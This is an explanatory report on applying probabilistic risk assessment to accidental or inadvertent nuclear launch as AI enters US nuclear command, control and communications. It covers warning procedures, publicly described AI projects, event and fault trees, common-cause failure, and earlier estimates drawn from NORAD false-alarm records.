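# Probabilistic risk assessment of accidents in AI-integrated nuclear command systems

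## What is a nuclear command system, and where is AI entering it?

A nuclear command system consists of the sensors, communication links, people and procedures through which a nuclear-armed state learns that it may be under attack and sends orders to its nuclear forces. Specialists call it nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The system can fail when leaders need it, or it can contribute to a mistaken launch. Reactor engineers estimate the chance of rare accidents with probabilistic risk assessment, a method that lists the ways a system can fail, estimates the probability of each and adds them up. A few analysts have applied this method to nuclear command. Armed forces are now bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into parts of the system, which adds components that the earlier analysts did not have to consider.

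Open sources describe the American system in far more detail than any other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), an article by a retired Air Force lieutenant general, says the Air Force alone owns more than 100. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, cites the five functions listed in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review: detecting and characterizing an attack, adapting war plans, connecting the president with advisers, carrying out presidential orders, and managing the forces. Designers must ensure that the weapons can always be used when the president orders it, and never without that order. These requirements are in tension because a lock that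 slows an intruder also slows an authorized crew.

### From a sensor signal to a launch order

In the American warning chain, infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust within the first minutes of flight. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then detect the missile itself as it climbs into view. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes what happens next at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning center.

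A signal from one sensor system prompts a Missile Display Conference, in which operators investigate the data. They dismiss most signals as false at this stage. If a second sensor system corroborates the first, NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference and states either low or high confidence that an attack is under way. High confidence leads to a Missile Attack Conference, where the president and the secretary of defense are first briefed and must decide whether to launch before the apparent attack lands. Barrett and colleagues drew this account from unclassified work of the 1980s and 1990s, so names and thresholds may differ today. In 2026, Hays described the same escalating pattern, with a final round of execution conferences to oversee the sending of orders.

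An attack warning needs confirmation from a second sensor because every detector gives false positives. Weather, a faulty computer chip and a misplaced training tape have all produced false signs of attack. Satellites and radars rely on different physics, so the same event seldom causes a false alarm in both. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may resemble a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it leaves no radar track. Engineers call the requirement for two kinds of sensor dual phenomenology. It protects against false alarms only to the extent that the two reports are independent, and a fault in a computer that handles both can corrupt both. It also needs a radar that faces the right way. Hays notes that the United States shut its southward-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves fewer instruments to confirm or refute a satellite report from that direction.

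Decision time is the number of minutes leaders have to decide before an apparent attack would arrive. Barrett and colleagues end it slightly earlier, at the "use-it-or-lose-it" point after which incoming warheads could prevent a coordinated counterattack. They allow up to half an hour for an intercontinental missile on optimistic assumptions, and effectively zero for a missile from a submarine close to the coast. Hays puts the total warning of an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes. Detection, corroboration and sending the order all take up part of that time.

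The launch posture determines how much evidence leaders require before they act. Under *launch on warning*, leaders can decide to launch before the warheads arrive on evidence from one family of sensors, either satellite or radar. *Launch under attack*, as Barrett and colleagues use the term, also means launching before the warheads land, but it requires both families to indicate an attack. Waiting for the second family filters out false alarms but takes minutes. Leaders can also ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Usage varies, and Hays reserves "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations, which comes much later and is much safer with respect to false alarms.

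The United States keeps secret which posture it follows at a given moment, and Hays describes the ambiguity as deliberate. Barrett and colleagues therefore assumed that both the United States and Russia use the stricter two-sensor standard in calm periods and the looser one in a crisis. In their model, an unresolved Missile Display Conference during a crisis can lead directly to a Missile Attack Conference. If their assumption is right, confirmation from a second sensor is not required in a crisis, when leaders are most ready to believe that an attack is coming.

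If the president decides to launch, the remaining steps transmit the order. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and picks from prepared strike options in a briefcase that a military aide carries. The Pentagon's command center and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs the nuclear forces, turn the choice into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and send it by several radio and satellite routes at once. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. At least two people must act together, and electronic locks keep most weapons from arming without the right code. Commanders can recall bombers but cannot disable an intercontinental missile after it leaves its silo.

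### Kinds of unintended launch

Barrett and colleagues distinguish several routes to nuclear war. In an *accidental or unauthorized launch*, failed safeguards or procedures allow a weapon to detonate or a missile to launch without an order from leaders. In an *inadvertent launch*, leaders order a launch because they wrongly believe they are under attack. In a *deliberate* first attack, leaders understand the situation correctly and choose to strike. An assessment of accidents covers the first two and leaves deliberate attack to the study of deterrence, since the command system is then working as its leaders intend.

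Each kind of accident has different safeguards. Codes, locks and the two-person rule exist to stop a launch that nobody ordered. They do not protect against an inadvertent launch, in which the order is genuine and the codes are valid. The safeguards against an inadvertent launch are the sensors and the conferences, along with the judgment of the people who take part in those conferences. Most of the AI projects that officials have described publicly would feed information to those people.

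### Where AI is in use, and where officials want it

Hays traces automation in nuclear command to a 1950s air-defense network whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptors. By the 1970s, warning satellites relied on automatic recognition of missile plumes. Whether nuclear command already uses AI therefore depends on what counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) separates classic AI, which follows rules that programmers wrote, from machine learning, which finds patterns in training data, and from generative AI such as ChatGPT.

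The evidence of actual use is strongest for **early warning**. The Federation's report summarizes an unclassified workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, some from government. It states that the United States already uses classic AI to fuse data from several command centers for tactical warning. It describes work on machine learning as likely and leaves open whether the military is considering generative AI. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives a similar account as of November 2026, in which semi-automated systems detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret the results.

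The public evidence of machine learning in early warning consists of development and experimental projects. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, to reduce false tracks. Agahi lists this software among the ways AI might make warning more accurate. According to Hays, the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered data.

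In a more ambitious plan from September 2026, the Pentagon is seeking AI software that would merge radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The Defense Innovation Unit's solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for new data to reach the display within five seconds, and ideally within two. The software should also attach a confidence score to each alert and supply both human analysts and automated command-and-control workflows. The solicitation refers to missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear command. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the software as a tool for missile defense, while Agahi discusses it as a possible aid to nuclear warning. Missile defense and nuclear warning share several radars, so a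 link is plausible but remains an inference.

The quantity of data adds to the pressure for such tools. GAO (2026), the auditing office of the US Congress, describes a planned constellation of at least 300 to 500 low-orbit satellites to detect and track missiles. Today's main warning satellites are certified for nuclear use, but Hays points out that the newer networks are arriving faster than the Pentagon can work out how to certify them. Hays also asks how much weight their lower-quality data should carry in deciding whether to wake the president.

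In **intelligence analysis**, by contrast, AI is clearly in use, though not under a nuclear label. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. Analysts who watch a conventional conflict also shape what leaders believe about a nuclear adversary. Shanahan considers this indirect influence almost certain, and warns that decision-makers may not know that AI contributed to an assessment they are using. Nobody has publicly documented a specific case, so this too is an inference, though a well-founded one. This indirect influence also makes it harder to decide where an accident model should draw the system's boundary.

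In **communications**, officials have mostly described uses of AI they would like to see. Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, reported on a panel where Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command imagined AI choosing the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. Neuman argued that signals will travel along so many routes, some of them compromised, that no human operator could pick the best one in time. Work on using AI to defend the networks against intrusion is further along. Scharre and Depp name cybersecurity as an area of NC3 where work on AI continues, even though nuclear uses as a whole take "a back seat" to other Pentagon priorities.

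**Maintenance** raises the fewest objections. Col. Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the same panel that AI could find trends in historical data that would help plan repairs and upgrades before a system fails. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reported in August 2026 that the Air Force wants a single AI interface for the roughly 60 disconnected systems that hold maintenance records for the Minuteman III, its land-based nuclear missile. This plan concerns the missiles more than the command network. Participants in the Federation's workshop agreed that AI in maintenance carries little risk and might make the weapons safer.

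**Planning and decision support** are the functions closest to the launch decision. In October 2024 Gen. Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, said that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". A month later he said that if the president asks for a way to carry out some task, STRATCOM would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. Trevithick quotes both remarks, along with Cotton's insistence that AI must never make the decision itself. Cotton's remarks confirm that the tools were being developed, but the public record does not show what they compute or whether they are in service. His successor, Adm. Richard Correll, gave no more detail in an August 2026 speech. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Correll listed the modernization of nuclear command and the integration of AI side by side, without saying how far one includes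 the other.

These statements are hard to reconcile with Shanahan's judgment in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Six months earlier, Neuman had said that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3, and Cotton had told the Senate about "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Shanahan's claim is too strong for American intentions in warning, communications and planning support, but it is better supported for the launch decision. Hays, writing later, makes the narrower claim that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to integrate AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3. Old equipment also slows adoption. According to the Federation's workshop, much of the American network is not modern enough to run current AI, and the government had no agreed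 guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add it.

Little is public about AI in other nuclear states' command systems. Scharre and Depp note that China agreed publicly with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but a pledge about launch decisions does not show what software a Chinese warning center uses. Hays advises American planners to expect increasingly sophisticated AI in Russian and Chinese command systems, but this is a forecast. Shanahan adds that some other nuclear states separate nuclear and conventional systems even less clearly than the United States does, so AI bought for conventional use may spread more easily into nuclear systems there. Analysts of accidental war have long filled such gaps by using the United States as a model. Barrett and colleagues, for example, treated Russian warning procedures as functionally equivalent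 to American ones, despite known differences. This approach is much weaker for AI components because most details of the American ones are also secret.

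## How does probabilistic risk assessment work?

Reactor engineers developed most of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and it is easiest to learn from a reactor because the equipment is publicly documented. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, breaks risk into three questions in its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024): what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

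Analysts begin by choosing the outcome they want to prevent, which for a reactor is usually damage to the fuel in the core. They then list the initiating events, the faults or disturbances that could lead to it, such as a broken cooling pipe or a loss of outside power. For each event, they estimate how often it happens, identify which safeguards would have to fail for it to damage the core, and estimate how likely those failures are.

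Reactor analysts assess consequences in stages. A Level 1 assessment estimates how often the core would be damaged, Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material would escape, and Level 3 estimates the resulting illness and economic loss. Uncertainty grows with each level, because engineers understand a plant's protective systems well, but the harm to people depends on conditions such as the wind that day. An assessment that estimates the yearly probability of a mistaken nuclear launch, but not the death toll, corresponds to Level 1.

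### Event trees: from the first fault to the accident

*PRA Nuclear Power Safety* (Lochbaum, 2016) gives a small example in which the initiating event is a loss of feedwater, the water that normally replaces what the reactor boils away. Five other pump systems can supply water, and the core stays cool if any one of them delivers enough. The event tree starts at the loss of feedwater and splits at each pump system into a success branch and a failure branch. Every success branch ends safely, so the only path to core damage is the one on which all five systems fail.

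Lochbaum gives the five systems failure probabilities of 0.95, 0.26, 0.12, 0.32 and 0.28, deliberately inflated to keep the numbers readable. The first is high because the pumps in that system serve the control rods and can replace the feedwater only when the reactor is producing little heat. Multiplying the five gives the probability that all five fail, which is 0.00266, or about 0.3 percent.

That is the probability of core damage once the feedwater has already failed. The yearly rate of the whole chain also depends on how often the feedwater fails:

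chain rate = initiating rate × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ

where each q is the failure probability of one safeguard. If a plant lost its feedwater once in ten years (an invented figure), the chain would have a rate of 0.1 × 0.00266 = 0.000266 per year, or about once in 3,800 years.

Each q is a conditional probability. The 0.12 for the third system must be the chance that it fails when the first two have already failed, which may be higher than its failure rate under normal conditions. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) recommends the same approach for nuclear war, building each scenario's probability from a series of conditional probabilities.

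Analysts repeat the exercise for every initiating event and add the chain rates. They have to avoid counting an accident twice. Lochbaum's example is a loss of outside power, which itself causes a loss of feedwater and should enter the sum only once. The total, x, is a rate per year, and the probability of at least one accident in t years is

P = 1 − exp(−xt)

For small risks this is almost the same as xt. A rate of 0.001 per year over 30 years gives 2.96 percent, against 3 percent from multiplication. The difference matters for larger risks. At 0.02 per year over 50 years, xt equals 1, but the probability of an accident is 63 percent. The formula treats accidents as independent. If the rate changes, say between calm years and a crisis, the analyst replaces xt with the sum of each period's rate times its length.

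Two-way branches are a simplification. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), a review of the method by seven experts, points out that a valve may leak rather than open or close, and that fires vary in size. Analysts can add branches for partial failures, but this makes the tree larger and gives them more probabilities to estimate.

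### Fault trees: from the accident back to its causes

The event tree needs a failure probability for each safeguard, which analysts usually get from a fault tree. They start with the failure and work backward to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Reactor analysts adopted the technique from nuclear weapons work. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used it in 1962 to analyze the safety of the Minuteman missile's launch control system.

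The second pump system in Lochbaum's example runs on a steam turbine. Reduced to four parts, it needs a valve that admits steam, a valve that lets water into the reactor, and water from either a storage tank or a pool. Its fault tree looks like this, with component probabilities invented to match Lochbaum's 0.26:

```
Pump system delivers no water
└─ OR
   ├─ steam valve stays shut          0.1
   ├─ injection valve stays shut      0.1
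   └─ AND
      ├─ no water from the tank       0.3
      └─ no water from the pool       0.3
```

The output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs, while an AND gate requires all of them. The failures of the two water sources sit under an AND gate because either source alone can feed the pump.

A cut set is a set of faults that together cause the failure, and it is minimal if removing any fault from it would prevent the failure. This tree has three minimal cut sets: the steam valve alone, the injection valve alone, and the tank together with the pool. Faults in the steam valve and the tank would also stop the pump, but that set is not minimal because the steam valve fault is enough. The list is useful even before anyone has estimated a probability, because each minimal cut set with only one fault identifies a part whose failure alone defeats the whole system.

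If faults are independent, the analyst multiplies the probabilities under an AND gate, so the two water sources fail together with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. For the OR gate, the analyst calculates the probability that no cut set occurs and subtracts it from one: 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.91) = 0.26. Adding the probabilities of the three cut sets gives 0.29, which is too high because it counts some cases twice. With realistic probabilities of one in a thousand or less, the difference is negligible, so analysts often just add.

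Both kinds of tree contain only the failures that somebody thought of. Lewis and colleagues considered a complete tree impossible even in principle, and asked for reasonable assurance that the omissions are small. This assurance is easier to give for valves than for software that learns. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that classical PRA assumes engineers can specify failure modes in advance, and that large language models fit this assumption poorly, partly because they can fail in ways that hide the error.

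### Common-cause failure

Multiplying the failure probabilities of several safeguards quickly produces a tiny number, which is often wrong because the safeguards share a weakness. *WASH-1400*, an NRC history of the subject (Bartel, 2016), gives the example of two pumps that both fail because the same crew maintained them incorrectly. On a larger scale, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in March 1975 burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. An analyst who had treated those circuits as independent would have put the chance of losing them together at practically zero.

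The simplest correction is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them together, while the rest occur independently. If each of n identical safeguards fails with probability q, then very nearly

P(all fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

If q = 0.01, two fully independent safeguards would both fail once in 10,000 demands. With a common cause included at β = 0.1, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about once in 930 demands. Adding a third safeguard would lower the independent probability a hundredfold, to one in a million. With the common cause, it lowers the probability only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because the shared cause defeats the third safeguard as well.

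In the two-sensor rule for attack warnings, β would be the share of false alarms whose cause affects both satellite and radar reports. Reactor analysts estimate β from the pooled records of many plants. Without such records, analysts have to rely on judgment to set β, which determines more than 90 percent of the answer in the example above.

An early attempt at reactor PRA lost credibility partly because it neglected shared causes. In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a catastrophic accident. The contractor's estimates ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ per year. Bartel notes that, at the lower end, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission attributed the error largely to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents and did not publish the work.

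### Uncertainty ranges and importance rankings

Analysts seldom know these inputs exactly, so they describe each one with a probability distribution over a range of values. They then use Monte Carlo sampling to see how uncertainty in the inputs affects the estimated accident rate. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the accident rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results is the uncertainty range.

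Suppose a chain multiplies three inputs, and the analyst is 90 percent sure that the true value of each lies between a third of the middle estimate and three times that estimate. If the errors are independent and the inputs follow lognormal distributions, the usual choice for quantities uncertain by a factor, 90 percent of the results fall within a factor of 6.7 of the middle one. This is smaller than 27 (3 × 3 × 3) because a random draw seldom takes all three inputs to the same extreme. If one expert supplied all three numbers and is consistently too optimistic, however, a factor of 27 is the right one. In the independent case, the mean is also about twice the middle estimate, since the high results lie much further out than the low ones, so a reader who sees a single number from a PRA needs to know whether it is the mean or the middle estimate.

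When assessors of AI systems have no failure data, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) advises them to choose an order-of-magnitude band rather than a precise probability.

Analysts can use the same model to find which parts matter most. One method is to assume that a safeguard has failed and recalculate the risk. In Lochbaum's example, taking the third pump system out of service raises the chance of core damage from 0.27 percent to 2.2 percent, about eight times as high. Taking out the control-rod pumps multiplies the original chance by only 1.05, because they would probably have failed anyway. The opposite method is to assume that a system never fails. Lochbaum shows that, across all of a plant's accident chains combined, perfect emergency diesel generators would cut the rate of core damage by slightly more than 25 percent, a perfect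 emergency water system by nearly 37 percent, and a perfect compressed-air system by 2 or 3 percent.

These rankings are often more trustworthy than the total, because if every estimate is too low by the same factor, the total is wrong but the order of importance is unchanged. The rankings can still be wrong, however. An analyst who misses a common cause of failure in two backups may rank them as valuable when they add almost no protection.

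### Estimating a probability when nothing has failed yet

Some components have never failed, and for these the obvious estimate, failures divided by trials, is zero. Nobody should believe that after ten trials.

One remedy is to find the largest failure probability p that would still be reasonably consistent with a record of no failures. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A hundred trials without a failure therefore give a 95 percent upper bound of about 3 percent. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

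The Bayesian method produces a full distribution. The analyst writes down a prior, which expresses how plausible each value of p seemed before the trials, and reweights it by the chance that p would have produced the observed record. With a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the density after n trials without failure is

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

The mean of this distribution is 1/(n + 2), and its 95 percent upper bound is again about 3/n when n is large.

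Analysts can also use other priors. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for those who want to assume little, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. An analyst with records from similar equipment might choose a prior with a mean of one failure in 1,000. The prior of this kind in the table has the density 999(1 − p)⁹⁹⁸, which is equivalent to starting from a uniform prior and adding 998 failure-free trials that nobody has performed on this component.

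| Trials without failure | Uniform prior: mean (95% bound) | Jeffreys prior: mean (95% bound) | Prior from similar equipment: mean (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% (24%) | 4.5% (17%) | 0.10% (0.30%) |
| 100 | 0.98% (2.9%) | 0.50% (1.9%) | 0.09% (0.27%) |
| 1,000 | 0.10% (0.30%) | 0.05% (0.19%) | 0.05% (0.15%) |

After ten trials, the uniform prior gives a mean 84 times as high as the prior from similar equipment. After 1,000 trials, it is only twice as high. With little data, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, regard priors that assume little as pessimistic and find that data from similar equipment often give more accurate results. Using such data requires a case that the equipment is similar, which is easier to make for a new model of pump than for a component with no close equivalent.

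The same rule applies to time. If no accidents occur in T years, the 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/T per year. When Lewis and colleagues wrote in 1978, large commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That record alone could not rule out a rate of one melt per 100 reactor-years, so any claim of a lower rate had to come from the trees. Panel member Frank von Hippel, a physicist, doubted that PRA could ever show with high confidence that the risk was well below the upper bound from operating experience.

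### The Reactor Safety Study and its reception

The panel was reviewing the first full PRA of a nuclear reactor, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which covered two plants. The Atomic Energy Commission had started the project in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, and more than 50 people worked on it for about three years. The study changed what engineers worried about. Designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but according to Bartel, the study found that small leaks deserved more attention.

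Its press release went beyond its evidence by saying that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. After complaints in Congress, the NRC appointed the review panel.

Lewis and colleagues judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that its error ranges were too narrow. They blamed too little data, poor treatment of common-cause failure and faulty statistics. Some errors overstated the risk, such as giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as the crew at Browns Ferry had done. Where data were inadequate, the panel advised analysts to use the trees to map possible accidents and to state the limits of their knowledge, rather than feel pressed to quantify everything.

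The nuclear industry disputed part of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the panel's findings with earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high. It also estimated that the error ranges were 13 times too small, which agreed with the panel's firmest criticism.

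In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a new policy statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Its staff could still use the estimates to compare designs or rank accident sequences if they took the panel's criticisms into account.

Ten weeks later, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Pumps that supplied cooling water stopped, and a maintenance error kept the backup pumps from delivering water. A relief valve then stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Coolant drained away, and the operators, misled by their instruments, made the accident severe by shutting off pumps that the core needed. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks of this kind as a path to core damage. But as Bartel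 points out, it had not included a sequence in which operators turn off the pumps because they misread a meter, and it had analyzed a different design of reactor.

The accident nevertheless restored the method's standing. Both major investigations recommended wider use of PRA, and the NRC eventually made that its general policy. *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) calls for more PRA wherever the methods and data support it, but only as a complement to the older practices of deterministic regulation and defense in depth. In the deterministic approach, regulators specify a set of accidents that every plant must withstand, whatever their probability. Defense in depth means never relying on a single barrier or procedure for safety. The commission had also adopted numerical safety goals by then, though it did not use them to license individual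 plants.

The policy statement notes that in 1995 methods were not yet fully developed for estimating the influence of management and organization, or errors of commission, in which people take a harmful action instead of omitting a necessary one. This weakness matters more for nuclear command than for reactors. The operators at Three Mile Island made an error of commission when they shut off the pumps, and so would leaders who ordered a launch on a false warning.

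## What have earlier estimates of accidental nuclear war found?

Few analysts have tried to estimate the probability of accidental nuclear war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) found only a handful of earlier studies, from seven decades, on the probability of nuclear war of any kind. The models of false alarms are the most useful for assessing AI because they estimate the baseline risk, which is the yearly probability of an accident without AI in the command system. Their estimates range from about one in 20,000 to several percent per year.

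### The NORAD record

These models rely on the same seven years of American data. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives NORAD's counts of the conferences it called to evaluate possible attacks. Here, a first-level alarm is one that led to a Missile Display Conference, and a second-level alarm is one that led to a Threat Assessment Conference.

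| Year | First-level alarms | Second-level alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

Marsh attributes the sixfold rise in first-level alarms to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. Nobody outside the military can extend the table, because NORAD has released no such figures since the mid-1980s.

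Four of the six second-level alarms, in the fall of 1979 and the spring of 1980, drew international attention. Barrett's 2016 RAND Corporation paper, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, describes two causes. In 1979 a training tape ran by mistake on NORAD's warning computers and showed a large Soviet missile strike. In 1980 a faulty computer chip generated signs that missiles were heading for the United States. The requirement for two kinds of sensor could not screen out the chip's signals, because the fault arose outside both the satellites and the radars.

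A simpler check caught these errors. In each of the six cases, according to Marsh, the sensor sites reported no indication of a launch on their own displays. By 1985, NORAD would probably have responded to such reports by looking for a fault in its own computers, without calling a Threat Assessment Conference. The number of second-level alarms therefore depends on procedure as well as equipment. Later modelers who used these counts as a rate of alarms backed by two sensors were counting events that no second sensor had confirmed.

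### False alarms that outlast the decision time

Marsh used the counts to compare two launch policies. Under launch on warning, a single unconfirmed alarm could lead to a launch. There had been six second-level alarms in seven years, which Marsh treated as one per year, so about once a year a president would have to decide whether to retaliate. Accidental wars would be that frequent only if the president retaliated every time.

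Under a launch-under-attack policy, an accidental launch would require two separate false alarms, one from satellites and one from radar, to overlap. Marsh allowed three minutes to carry out a launch order, so for an intercontinental missile with a flight time of 30 minutes, the second alarm must begin within 27 minutes of the first. If false alarms arrive independently, the chance of an overlap is very nearly the alarm rate times the length of the window. With one alarm per year, that chance is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.000051, and the expected wait for an overlap is 19,467 years. For a submarine missile, the window is nine minutes and the expected wait is about 58,400 years. Marsh concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident under this policy, though she noted that sabotage and the spread of nuclear weapons would shorten the wait.

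The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors in the satellite and radar reports are independent. If one false alarm in 100 had a cause that affected both reports, the expected wait at one alarm per year would fall from 19,467 years to about 100. Marsh assumed that the computers were highly reliable and excluded human error, so the calculation leaves out faults like the training tape and the chip, which could make both reports wrong together.

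Other modelers of the 1980s were more pessimistic. In a 1984 simulation, Sennott and Crissey counted every first-level conference as a false alarm and assumed that retaliation would be automatic if operators could not resolve the alarm in time. Marsh objected that people judge the data at every step and that nothing launches automatically. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) then estimated the chance that a serious false alarm would remain unresolved during a crisis, when a leader might feel great pressure to launch. They did not estimate how often crises occur, so their result is a probability given a crisis, not a yearly risk.

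### A full fault tree for the United States and Russia

Barrett and colleagues supplied the missing steps in 2013. They built a fault tree for an inadvertent launch by either country, which simplifies to this:

```
Leaders launch on a false warning
└─ OR
   ├─ in calm: AND
   │  ├─ no US-Russia crisis
   │  ├─ second-level alarm
   │  ├─ promotion to a Missile Attack Conference
   │  └─ decision to launch
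   └─ in a crisis: AND
      ├─ US-Russia crisis
      ├─ OR
      │  ├─ second-level alarm
      │  └─ first-level alarm, unresolved when decision time ends
      ├─ promotion to a Missile Attack Conference
      └─ decision to launch
```

A second-level alarm can come from an ordinary fault or from a terrorist nuclear attack that resembles a missile strike. First-level alarms, which occur dozens or hundreds of times a year, appear only in the crisis branch, for two reasons. NORAD reportedly gave intelligence about rising tension the same weight as a sensor report, so in a crisis one sensor could be enough for high confidence. NORAD also worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage.

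Whether a first-level alarm outlasts the decision time depends on how fast operators can explain it. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the time to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with mean y. The chance that it is still unresolved after a decision time w is then

P(unresolved) = exp(−w/y)

The supporting values appear in *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). The mean resolution time is between 1 and 6 minutes, most likely 3.5. Putting 3.5 minutes and the most likely crisis decision times into the formula gives:

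| Apparent attack | Decision time | Chance that the alarm is unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile, toward the United States | 20.25 min | 0.3% |
| Land-based missile, toward Russia | 16 min | 1% |
| Submarine missile, toward the United States | 3.25 min | 40% |
| Submarine missile, toward Russia | about 0 min | 100% |

At 149 first-level alarms a year, the middle value in NORAD's record, each country would have about nine in a three-week crisis. If all nine looked like missiles from nearby submarines, American operators would typically fail to resolve three or four in time, and Russian operators would resolve none. If all nine looked like land-based missiles, operators in both countries would probably resolve them all.

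Barrett and colleagues modeled the frequency of crises with a triangular distribution from 0 to 0.06 per year, with a peak at 0.02. The peak corresponds to one crisis in 50 years, with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as the only example, and the upper end corresponds to three. They assumed that each crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days, and drew alarm rates for both countries at random from the NORAD record.

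No records exist for the last step, the decision to launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of one false alarm that had reached a national leader as a possible reason to launch at once. It occurred in 1995, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that resembled a submarine missile, and Russia's leaders did not retaliate. They combined a uniform prior with this one trial without a launch, which gives a mean launch probability of one in three in calm periods. They found no applicable case for a crisis, so they used the uniform prior alone, which has a mean of one in two.

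In the model, leaders who receive a convincing false warning in peacetime therefore launch a third of the time. No evidence supports or rules out a figure that high, because it reflects ignorance about a decision that leaders have faced only once. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the method's shortcomings may be most obvious here.

### What the model estimates

Barrett and colleagues ran 10,000 random draws under two assumptions. In the base case, leaders might launch on a false warning at any time. In the alternative, they would believe such a warning only in a crisis.

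| Yearly probability of an inadvertent launch | Calm or crisis | Crisis only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90% range | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |
| Median if one country keeps its submarines far away | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Median if both do | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Median if one country lowers its alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Median if both do | 0.005 | 0.001 |

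The base-case range spans a factor of 350, and the crisis-only range spans a factor of 5,000. With these inputs, crises would occupy far less than 1 percent of the time but account for about half of the mean risk in the base case.

Moving submarines away from the other country's coast lengthens the decision time, so most first-level alarms no longer fall in the dangerous rows of the earlier table. In the crisis-only case, the median falls tenfold if both countries do it. The benefit depends on each side believing that the other's submarines have moved. A country that relied on this could also be more exposed to a surprise attack from close range.

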